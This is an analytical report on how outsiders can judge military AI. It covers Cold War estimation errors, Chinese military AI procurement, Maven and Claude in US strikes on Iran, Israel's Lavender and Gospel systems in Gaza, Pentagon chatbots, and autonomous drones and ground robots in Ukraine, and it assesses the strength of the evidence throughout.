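Satellite photographs settled the question of Soviet missile strength in 1961. That September, in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), the agencies judged that they had better support for their estimate than for any earlier one. Garthoff explains that Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better missile and deployed only four of the first type. Khrushchev had taken advantage of the secrecy that hid this weakness when he boasted.

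Garthoff blames the error on limited information and a habit of assuming the worst, because analysts thought that an underestimate could bring defeat while an overestimate would only waste money. Self-interest may also have contributed, since the Air Force, which gave the highest figures, flew America's own bombers and had a missile programme to fund. But the agencies also underestimated Soviet medium bombers and, in the early 1950s, the size of the Soviet army.

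### Could a state hide a lead in AI?

GCHQ's discovery was easy to hide because it took a few mathematicians and no special equipment, and there was no product on sale for a competitor to examine. Missiles were much harder to hide. The Soviet Union concealed its factories well, but it had to test its rockets, and American radar stations in Turkey could monitor one of the test ranges. Launch sites had to stand in the open, where satellites eventually photographed them.

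Training a frontier model, like building missiles, would probably be hard to hide, because a secret state programme would have to compete with companies for data centres, chips, electricity and engineers. Such a programme would be especially difficult for China, which is several years behind in producing advanced chips, according to American experts cited in Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which summarises an August 2026 New York Times investigation. Any chips for a hidden project would have to come out of a supply that Chinese companies already find too small.

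A state could get round this by training a model in a commercial data centre, which would look the same from the outside whoever was using it. A handful of researchers could also find a better training method and keep it secret, as Cocks did with his discovery, at least until they needed a large number of chips to use it. Copying a model also costs less than developing one. Through distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. A state could do this secretly with modest equipment, though the copy would usually be somewhat worse than the original.

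A secret lead is most plausible in narrow systems, such as software that recognises one kind of radar from classified recordings or breaks into one kind of network. A small team could build either, and outsiders would have no civilian version from which to judge how good it was. Such tools could matter a great deal in a war, but they would be far narrower than the secret frontier model people often imagine when they say that armed forces must be years ahead.

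### How outsiders estimate military AI

Outsiders work from indirect signs. Satellite images can show a new airfield, drone factory or data centre, but almost nothing about the quality of the software inside. Patents describe inventions in detail, but their owners may never build them, and governments can keep the most sensitive patents secret. A leak can expose what no photograph would, but the leaker chooses what to reveal and often has a motive for revealing it.

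Parades can mislead foreign analysts, as the CIA was misled in 1955, because the host decides what visitors see. China's parade in September 2025 included uncrewed ground vehicles and underwater drones as well as the aircraft that worried the Pentagon, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The companies behind much of China's military AI are easier to find in purchasing records than at parades. Defense One gives the example of Tengden, whose TB-001 drone was one of the first complete military systems known to come from a Chinese supplier not owned by the state.

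Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied these records several times. *Harnessed Lightning*, its study of 2020 purchases, is the source of the estimate of more than $1.6 billion a year. It found that AI accounted for only about 1.9 percent of the Chinese military's public contracts. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) used keyword searches and a language model to find 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024.

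Eleven of the 15 most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. But almost three-quarters of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies, most of them founded after 2010, won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. This suggests that China's military is drawing on the country's commercial AI industry, though McFaul and colleagues expect that many of these companies have informal or hidden links to the state.

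The 2,090 awards that included a price added up to $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 per contract. The yearly average, about $268 million, is roughly a sixth of what the earlier study estimated for 2020. It is very unlikely that China cut its spending on military AI by five-sixths while its leaders were calling for more. The two studies used different methods, and the newer total leaves out classified purchases, awards without a price and a batch of notices missing from early 2023. These figures are more useful for identifying suppliers than for measuring the size of the Chinese effort.

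Requests for bids show more about what the military wants. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, collected more than 9,000 requests from the same two years and closely read a large share. Many were for decision-support systems, which Chinese planners hope will make up for weaknesses in their officer corps. Others were for ways to detect American ships and submarines, counter American satellites, or create deepfakes. One described a system for controlling more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes.

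A request proves only that someone wanted a system, and many prototypes fail. The Chinese military published these requests partly to reach companies it did not normally deal with, so the requests over-represent small jobs and problems its usual suppliers had not solved. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons. They did not count requests by task because many were too vague or covered several tasks. The originals are no longer online, and the study does not cite individual documents, so other researchers cannot easily check its interpretations.

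The absence of weapons from public tenders does not show that China has no large AI weapons programme, because a classified programme is unlikely to invite bids on a public website. The Army's argument in 1960 was stronger because American intelligence was actively looking for launch sites and had some means of finding them.

### How far apart are the United States and China?

American experts cited by Hindustan Times estimate that China is about six months or less behind the United States in frontier models, but the article does not explain how they reached that figure. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites Arena results from Stanford's 2026 *AI Index* as evidence that the American lead is narrowing. Arena is a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The best American model there was 2.7 percent ahead of the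 best Chinese one, down from 17 percent in 2023.

The two figures are consistent, but neither measures military strength. Arena users vote on everyday answers and do not ask the models to plan an air defence or find flaws in a secure network. A leaderboard percentage can't be converted into months. Both countries' armed forces also have to connect a model to their own data, networks and weapons before it is of much use to them, which may take longer than six months.

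The evidence on combat drones is much weaker. *US, China race to build AI weapons*, by Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, cites three unnamed defence and intelligence officials in reporting that the Pentagon concluded its programme lagged behind China's. The article gives no figure for the gap in months or aircraft. It also says it is unclear which country is furthest ahead, since many programmes are still in development and budgets are classified.

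The officials may have had secret evidence as well as the parade, but outsiders cannot check any such evidence. The Pentagon also had a reason to stress the gap, because it was seeking a huge increase in drone funding. Dismissing the warning would still be rash, since China makes drones on an enormous scale and could well be ahead. But no public evidence distinguishes this claim from the bomber gap claim of 1955, which also began with aircraft flying past a reviewing stand.

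### Unreleased models

Published comparisons of frontier models leave out the ones that companies have not released. Before a company releases a new model, its staff can use it while they test it, so they can have something better than any outsider has. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not the model trained there. The most important hidden lead in general-purpose AI may therefore belong to a private developer.

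Anthropic's Mythos gives some idea of the size of such a lead. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a preview of the model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its advantage in finding them was less clear. In June Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The public waited about two months for something comparable, plus however long Anthropic had Mythos before announcing it. That is far shorter than the 16 years for differential cryptanalysis. IBM could sell its cipher without revealing the attack, whereas an AI company has to let customers use a model to earn much from it, and its competitors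 are close behind.

The NSA was one of the outside users. Hindustan Times reports that the agency tested Mythos on American military networks and used it to look for weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. At the time, the Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, and the Air Force had already told contractors to remove the company's products. NSA officials argued that finding and fixing flaws in military systems would be much harder without the model.

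The NSA's use of Mythos is better evidence against a secret government lead than most official statements, because the agency had to ask for an awkward exception to get the model. It does not rule out secret NSA tools that are better at particular jobs, and the agency may have wanted to study Mythos partly because adversaries might soon have something similar. Still, the agency that gave IBM technical advice on a cipher in the 1970s was relying on a company's model for some of its own specialist work by 2026.

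### Secrecy and outside testing

Classification limits how many people can find a mistake. At a Senate hearing in January 1960, senators asked CIA director Allen Dulles why forecasts of Soviet missiles had changed. Parkinson and Potter report that he gave a rough failure rate for Soviet tests but would not discuss how the CIA knew about the failures, because the sources were too sensitive. The senators remained sceptical of his lower forecasts, which were still much too high, and neither side could help the other correct its error.

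Secrecy also makes military AI hard for outsiders to test. To test target-recognition software, they would need the program, realistic images and a list of the conditions in which it is supposed to work, all of which may be secret. Internal reviewers have access, but they may share the developers' assumptions. James Ellis of GCHQ believed that closed communities of cryptographers were large enough to maintain quality. GCHQ's mathematics was sound, but its cryptographers overlooked digital signatures, which outsiders thought of within a few years.

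There are also serious reasons for secrecy. Coppersmith's team had found an attack that worked against many ciphers, and publishing it would have helped foreign code-breakers. A public report explaining how to fool a drone's target recognition would similarly help an enemy. Elbaum argues that even ordinary commercial releases are dangerous because Chinese developers can use American models' answers to train their own. He wants the Pentagon to place liaison officers inside AI companies. When they see a breakthrough, the Pentagon would arrange a period of exclusive military access before the public release. In some formal models of AI races, knowing more about a rival's progress can lead developers to take greater risks.

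However, distillation is a better argument against wide release than against outside testing. It requires many of a model's answers, which a rival would not get if a few vetted specialists tested the model under supervision. These tests could take place during Elbaum's window of exclusive access. Without them, the window would extend the period in which the armed forces relied on a model that no independent expert had examined. Publishing the results would still be risky if they described exploitable weaknesses, and treaty inspectors would face similar restrictions.

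The US government published the whole algorithm for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), so anyone could attack it, but kept the reasons for its design secret. Many people suspected that the unexplained design hid a "trap door" for the government. Outsiders could not tell whether the secrecy protected a strength or hid a flaw until they eventually rediscovered the secret attack technique and found that DES resisted it well. Militaries cannot disclose even this much about most weapons software, because an enemy with a copy could practise against it.

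Another option is to bring in outsiders under security clearance. In August 1959 the CIA asked a panel of eight experts to review its evidence on Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union had carried out only 15 test launches since the panel's last meeting, fewer than the 20 to 30 its members had expected, so they concluded that this was not a crash programme. This was an important correction, but the panel still thought that the Soviet Union might have 400 to 500 missiles ready by late 1962. Three of its members were senior officers from America's missile programmes. A panel on military AI would have trouble avoiding the same conflict of interest, since many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that sell them.

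## AI in intelligence, targeting and command

Armed forces tend to talk about new software once they have used it in combat, so wars reveal some of what is otherwise kept secret. The wars in Gaza and Iran have produced detailed accounts of decision-support systems in use. Most come from officials, companies that sell the software and soldiers who spoke anonymously, and the accounts differ on how much people still decide.

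### From sensor to strike

Armed forces call the sequence from finding a target to destroying it the "kill chain". It starts with sensor data. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) says that the Maven Smart System, the current version of the Pentagon's Maven, collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications. No staff could look through all of this. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the Pentagon started Maven because analysts searching drone footage frame by frame could not keep up.

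The next step is detection, in which a computer-vision model marks objects that resemble the types it has learned to recognise. Steckler finds that models for drones handle predefined types of equipment and people reasonably well. Judgments about context, such as telling a working vehicle from a wrecked one, need more sophisticated models that are still largely experimental. An analyst can check a marked object in seconds by looking at the image, but checking for objects the model missed takes far longer because someone has to go back to the original footage.

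The software then fuses its sources into one map. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that Maven gives commanders a single display in place of eight or nine systems. Unless the display shows where each report came from and how old it is, an officer cannot compare the reports, and an error in one source passes unnoticed into the combined picture. In a preliminary assessment of the strike that killed more than 170 people at a school in Minab, US Central Command blamed maps that did not show that a former military building had become a school.

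At the nomination step, the software proposes targets. Commanders using Maven with Claude, Anthropic's language model, can request lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, ranked by importance. Maven also suggests which unit should attack, from which direction and with what munitions. Commanders can question anything on the list but cannot quickly see what the ranking left out. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, argue that commanders increasingly judge information that algorithms have already filtered, rather than the raw information.

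The time a human reviewer can spend on each target depends on the number of targets and reviewers. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, cited by Steckler, said that computer vision raised the number of targets processed from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. At that rate, a single team working round the clock would have 17 seconds per target. Spending ten minutes on each would take more than 100 analysts working eight-hour shifts. But US forces struck only about 340 targets a day in Iran on average, and seven or eight analysts could have spent ten minutes on each of them. Hasty review is therefore avoidable, though a commander who wants more targets may still demand it. More time may also not be enough if reviewers have automation bias, a tendency, studied in experiments, to follow a machine's advice against other evidence.

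In the legal check, a lawyer considers whether the target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but it cannot settle how many deaths a particular advantage would justify. A lawyer with only a few minutes has to rely on the same file as the targeting officer. The Zambian Observer's *Targeting at "Machine Speed"* states that Maven also evaluates the legal grounds for a strike before a person sees it. The article is a weak source for such an important claim, and neither Stanley nor the campaign's commander makes it in the remarks that Klare quotes.

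Information about a target starts to go out of date after a strike is approved. An Israeli intelligence officer told +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, that one man was at home at 8 p.m., but the air force did not bomb the house until 3 a.m. By then he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Somebody could have checked again before the strike. Software that speeds up the earlier steps does little good if the aircraft arrives seven hours later.

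The last step is damage assessment. According to Klare, Maven can review reports of a strike and produce a new target list within minutes. A person can compare images from before and after the strike, but an image of a collapsed building does not show who was inside. This step deserves as much time as the others because an armed force learns from it how often its earlier judgments were wrong.

### Maven in the Iran campaign

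The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in 38 days. The count includes more than 2,000 command-and-control, 1,500 air-defence and 1,450 industrial targets. The White House said all 13,000 were legitimate military targets, but news organisations documented the destruction of civilian buildings.

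Officials have confirmed on the record that AI helped. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, credited "a variety of advanced AI tools" with sifting data in seconds, but did not name Maven. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Maven, told Tech Policy Press that her reporting identified it, and that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". Stanley has described Maven's functions publicly. By September, a Pentagon official put the number of Maven users at more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

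The more specific claims about Claude rest on two or three anonymous people who spoke to the Washington Post. According to Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), they said that Maven and Claude generated hundreds of potential targets with coordinates and ranked them while planners prepared for a possible attack. One said the combination turned weeks of planning into something close to real-time decisions. But if the system produced hundreds of targets before the war, the first day's strikes are poor evidence of real-time speed. Many of the other targets may have come from older lists. HSToday's *Algorithmic Warfare in the Iran Conflict* notes that Claude's precise function remains classified.

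Other claims are closer to advertising. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, Maven's main contractor, said at a company event that a system able to compress the kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Stanley called Maven revolutionary at another Palantir event. In an online demonstration, a Pentagon official said Maven "magically" turns a threat into a targeting workflow. When reporters asked how Maven had performed in Iran, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment.

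The military's use of Claude in the campaign, like the NSA's use of Mythos, is evidence against a secret government model of equal quality. Hours before the bombing began, President Trump gave agencies six months to remove Anthropic's technology because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The armed forces kept using Claude in the war. One of the Post's sources said that the Pentagon had become so dependent on it that the government might use its legal powers to keep access. The public accounts of Maven also describe nothing that informed outsiders would have thought impossible. However, the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* reports that Central Command's fact sheets mention "special capabilities we can't list here!", so the best-known system may not be the most advanced.

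### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's army has openly described one of its targeting systems, the Gospel, which mainly marks buildings. On 2 November 2023, less than a month into the war in Gaza, an army spokesperson said that it "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said earlier that year that an AI "machine" generated 100 new targets a day during the 2021 fighting. Before that, the army had sometimes produced 50 a year in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'* quotes both statements. They show that the army uses AI to find targets, but not how many of those targets were correct. The army also claims that the Gospel reduces civilian casualties, but critics cited in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) call the system unproven at best.

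The evidence about Lavender, a system that reportedly marks people as potential targets, comes mainly from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers interviewed for +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024). They said that developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. It then looked for similar patterns among Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it was added to a list of potential targets, which had 37,000 names at its peak.

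About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90 percent were linked to Hamas. The officers said that the army then let them treat Lavender's output almost as an order, without examining the intelligence behind it. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Two said that the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Software estimated how many civilians were in a house by taking the number of residents before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood's population that had supposedly left. If half had left, a house where ten people had lived was counted as holding five, even if several displaced families had moved in.

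Lavender's 90 percent accuracy figure probably did not hold for its whole list of 37,000 people. Even if it did, about 3,700 of them had no link to Hamas. The accuracy of a scoring system depends on the threshold, and an officer said that the army attacked people with lower scores on days when targets ran short. Ninety percent of 37,000 is 33,300, which is more than the roughly 30,000 members that Israel thought Hamas had in Gaza. Lavender also looked for members of Islamic Jihad, so the numbers are possible, but it would have had to find nearly every militant in the territory. More likely, accuracy fell as the list grew, or "Hamas operative" was defined very loosely. One source said that the training data included civil defence workers.

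The IDF, Israel's armed forces, rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. According to the statement, what the journalists called Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. The IDF also said that analysts must examine every target independently and that commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

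Much of the dispute may arise because the IDF describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. But they also disagree about whether the software predicts who is a militant. The IDF's denial that it does is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of an Israeli military AI centre. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, and said that the army had used it in 2021. He also stressed that people make the final decision, and he may have been describing a forerunner of Lavender.

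The officers' account has weaknesses too. Fortune (2024) could not verify it, and one officer said mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came about two weeks into the war. But later reporting supports much of the story. The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* found that the army used up much of its list of vetted targets within days, then adopted an unproven AI system to find more and often relied on a crude statistical model of civilian risk. Country News reports that the Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped choose or vet targets. The military acknowledged changing its rules after the Hamas attack of 7 October but said it had followed the law.

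Some of +972's sources defended the system. A senior officer trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, because the machine "did it coldly". The argument is serious because grief and anger can distort judgment. But in the officers' account, people still set the threshold and the number of civilians they were prepared to kill, and they did so in the weeks after the attack, when the same emotions could have affected them.

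### Chatbots for office work

The military AI that most American personnel use is much more ordinary. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to commercial chatbots. It initially offered only a version of Google's Gemini. According to Fortune (2026), it added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026, when the Pentagon reported 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million.

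Most of the known tasks are clerical. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the example of writing a job description, and said that staff could load their papers into the system and get a draft report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. DefenseScoop (2026), which quotes these examples, also reports that 50,000 people had signed up for training, about 3 percent of the users claimed at the time. Staff can also build their own agents, and had made 100,000 by April. Google's Kelly (2026) describes the tool for building them as one for unclassified work, which is very different from work on the target lists in Maven.

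The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reports Michael's June figure as 1.5 million daily users, up from 80,000 at launch, but this was probably the number of people who had used the platform at some point. In May the Pentagon reported 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts since launch, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026), which is 44 prompts per user in about five months. If 1.3 million people had each typed one prompt a day, they would have reached 57 million in about six weeks. Many of the users may have tried the platform only a few times. Much of the growth came in the first few weeks, since another official had already counted 800,000 users by 9 January, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

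The Pentagon has a reason to prefer the larger number, because its January strategy treats adoption rates as a "decisive" measure of progress. Google and OpenAI also have an interest in announcing how many personnel can use their products. Still, a draft that saves even 50 hours of staff time is worth having if checking it for invented facts does not take as long. But Michael's comparison of five hours with 200 was an illustration, and he did not say who had measured it.

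### Faster strikes and their results

Comparing Israel's successive campaigns in Gaza gives a rough test of how much AI increases the pace of a war. The figures below come from +972's report on the Gospel and, for Iran, from the White House. The daily rates are calculated from those figures.

| Campaign | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
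| Gaza, 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| Gaza, 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| Gaza, 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| Gaza, 2023 (first 35 days) | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |
| Iran, 2026 (US strikes, first 38 days) | more than 13,000 | 38 | 342 |

Israel already had an AI system that generated targets in 2021, yet it struck fewer targets per day than in 2008 or 2012. The rate tripled in 2023, when the army also began targeting junior militants and accepted more civilian deaths. AI may still have been necessary for that pace. Intelligence sources told +972 that in 2014 and 2021 the air force had run out of targets with military value after a few weeks or less. But if the system was producing 100 new targets a day in 2021, the shortage suggests that many had little military value. Most plausibly, AI let the army keep up a pace it had chosen for other reasons.

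In Iran, the supply of targets does not seem to have limited the campaign. If the system could process 5,000 targets a day, it could handle more than ten times as many as US forces struck on an average day. Aircraft, munitions and approval time are more likely to have set the limit. If so, faster processing could help commanders choose better targets or respond to a missile launcher that is about to move, but it would not add many strikes.

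American commanders argue that speed gave them an advantage. Cooper said that AI helped his officers make decisions faster than the enemy could react, and other officials say that constant strikes kept Iran from rebuilding what it had lost. But Steckler's August 2026 study finds that AI made US strikes faster and more numerous without bringing strategic success. He compares the strike totals to those of Vietnam, where hundreds of thousands of attack sorties proved a poor measure of progress. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few tankers that tried to pass the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

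These results are strong evidence against Karp's claim that such a system makes an adversary obsolete, but weaker evidence against the software itself. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do, and nobody had asked Maven whether bombing could achieve the government's aims. The software could therefore be good at finding missile batteries even if the government did not know how to win the war.

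### What observation in wartime cannot show

Nobody can test how the Iran campaign would have gone without Maven. US forces might have struck half as many targets and lost more aircraft, or struck nearly as many with a larger staff. Earlier wars are poor comparisons because the enemy, the weapons and the rules for attacks were different. Claims about civilian deaths have the same problem. Casualty figures don't show how many people would have survived if analysts had chosen every target by hand, so neither Israel nor its critics can use them to establish whether the Gospel saved lives.

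A comparison within one campaign would be more informative. Investigators could take random samples of targets nominated by software and targets that analysts found unaided, then check how many in each sample matched their descriptions in the target files. They would also need logs of how long reviewers spent on each target and how often they rejected one. A low rejection rate alone could mean either that the software was accurate or that reviewers were not paying attention.

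The armed forces may have made such comparisons, but the records are classified. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge claims about Israel's systems without access to them. Even access might not be enough, because the officers who described Lavender said the army had stopped doing damage assessments for junior militants to save time. If they are right, nobody recorded how many of those strikes killed the intended person, or who else died.

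## Drones and ground robots in combat and production

Drone crews film most of their attacks, so the public knows more about robots in combat than about targeting software. Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, which Russia invaded in 2022. Mykhailo Fedorov, who until recently was Ukraine's defence minister and expanded its drone force, says drones carry out over 95 percent of battlefield strikes, according to Thomas (2026) in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, in The Straits Times, gives an estimate that drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties. The figures measure different things, since a strike on an empty vehicle causes no casualties, but even by the lower one, drones are the main weapon of the war.

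### How a small attack drone works

The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, usually a quadcopter with a camera, a radio and an explosive charge. The pilot flies it into the target. Unlike a consumer drone, it does not steady itself, so the pilot has to control its tilt, direction and power throughout the flight. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, reports that the drone's video can reach the pilot two to three seconds late. A truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time.

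A drone's radio link is its main weakness. Hills and buildings block it, and jammers drown it out with noise on the same frequencies. Ukrainian companies therefore sell small modules, often just a chip and a camera, that take over one part of the pilot's job.

Some modules navigate without satellite signals. The computer tracks how the ground moves between camera frames to estimate how far the drone has flown, or compares the view with stored satellite images. Ukraine's long-range drones use the second method to cross a belt of Russian jammers 60 kilometres wide. This method works less well for FPV drones because, Steckler finds, no comparable stock of images exists for low altitudes. On short flights, one popular module, the VGI-9, simply holds the drone's height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area.

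Lock-on, also called terminal guidance, steers a drone through the last few hundred metres to its target. The pilot finds a target and flips a switch. One algorithm then follows the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone towards it, and neither needs a radio link. A drone guided this way will usually hit a tank but can't reliably hit the tank's weakest point.

Target recognition software marks objects that look like tanks, trucks or soldiers. CSIS found that it worked at a range of about one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres earlier in the war. Engineers have to retrain it often because both armies use decoys and camouflage. According to Steckler, the best detection models that fit on a small onboard computer perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions.

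Coordination between drones is the least developed function. In a true swarm, drones would share what they see and divide up targets themselves. CSIS found only small experiments in 2025, and in January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules, called the state of swarming "overstated". Drones that coordinate by radio can also be jammed.

In most of these systems a person still picks the target, so they are not autonomous weapons, but a system can easily become one. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes a drone that an operator guides to the right area and that searches for a target by itself if contact fails. Under the Pentagon's definition, that drone would become an autonomous weapon when it lost contact. The same expert warns that an error on a long flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops.

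Little of this technology is new. Steckler points out that American weapons have used target recognition, terminal guidance and backup navigation for decades, and that the main changes are in cost and scale. The Fourth Law's module, for example, costs about $300 per drone. The drone war has therefore given little support to the idea that armed forces were hiding robots far more advanced than the public knew. A lead in hardware is also brief once an enemy can recover the wreckage. CSIS reports that either side can copy the other's hardware within weeks, which is why Ukrainian companies encrypt their software.

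### Jamming and hit rates

Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within 200 to 300 metres. A piloted drone that enters this range loses its link just when it needs the most precise steering. A drone that has locked on to its target from a kilometre away can fly through the jammed zone without a link. Autonomy therefore becomes more useful to an army as its enemy fields more jammers.

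CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but the figures are estimates, not a count of strikes, and some of the companies sell the equipment. CSIS describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, which is true only if the starting rate was 20 percent, since a rise from 10 percent would be seven- to eightfold.

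A soldier who tallied one team's missions in Ukraine reported in War on the Rocks that 43 percent of sorties hit the intended target and exploded properly. Counting missions the team had turned down because of weather, faults or jamming lowered the rate to between 20 and 30 percent. CSIS's interviewees put the success rate of highly skilled pilots at 30 to 50 percent. Terminal guidance may therefore raise a good crew's success rate by less than double, while helping a poor crew far more. That would still matter a great deal to an army that has to train pilots quickly.

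Ukraine tested the modules under common conditions in September 2026. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) reports that each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving target from more than 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Companies passed if they hit the target in two of three attempts, and six of the seven passed. That result is consistent with a hit rate of 70 to 80 percent, but a module that hit half the time would have had an even chance of passing. The reported conditions also did not include jamming, which is the main reason to buy such a module.

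Ukraine's Ministry of Defence states in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold between January and September, but it does not give the number of strikes. The starting number was probably low, because only about one in 200 of the drones Ukraine bought in 2024 were AI-enhanced (10,000 of nearly two million). Ukraine also trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which suggests it did not expect to replace them soon.

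Many drones now use a much simpler solution to jamming, a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot that no jammer can block. One of these, the Ukrainian-made Shrike 10 Fiber, won the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

FPV drones have made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, and Ukraine increasingly sends supplies by remote-controlled ground robot. The robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Most were supply runs. Typical loads weigh 200 to 300 kilograms, as Censor.NET notes in *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). Robots also lay and clear mines, scout, attack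 positions and evacuate the wounded. But robots account for at most 0.3 percent of medical evacuations, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026).

The mission counts call for some caution because units earn points for successful missions and spend them on equipment. This gives them a reason to log every trip and perhaps to split one load into two. Even so, commanders value the machines. One told News Anyway that the Ukrainian army could not exist without them (*Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges*, 2026).

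Ukraine ordered 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in all of 2025, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy wants industry to build 50,000 by the end of the year. By October, many of the 25,000 had probably not arrived or had already been destroyed, since if all had been in service they would have averaged little more than one trip each that month.

The best loss figures are for Russian robots. Ukrainian drones destroyed or disabled 4,073 of them between January and 23 November 2026, according to Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026). Ukraine's defence ministry says specialists checked video of every hit. The monthly figure fell to 215 in March and peaked at 511 in August. Without knowing how many robots Russia was using, we cannot tell whether they became easier to hit or more numerous.

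People still steer nearly all of these robots. In April 2026 Zelenskyy announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry for the first time, and that the defenders had surrendered. *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (The Decoder, 2026) cautions that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous", since operators steered the machines by hand in a similar attack in December 2024.

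Driving is hard to automate because the ground is full of obstacles that an aircraft can ignore. In November 2026 a Ukrainian regiment announced that a robot had driven itself nearly 20 kilometres on a combat mission. Soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser to build a three-dimensional model. During the trip, operators could watch for mines and ambushes instead of steering. This reduces the operators' work, but a route that soldiers can scan in advance is much easier to drive than one that shellfire has just changed.

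### Who makes the most drones

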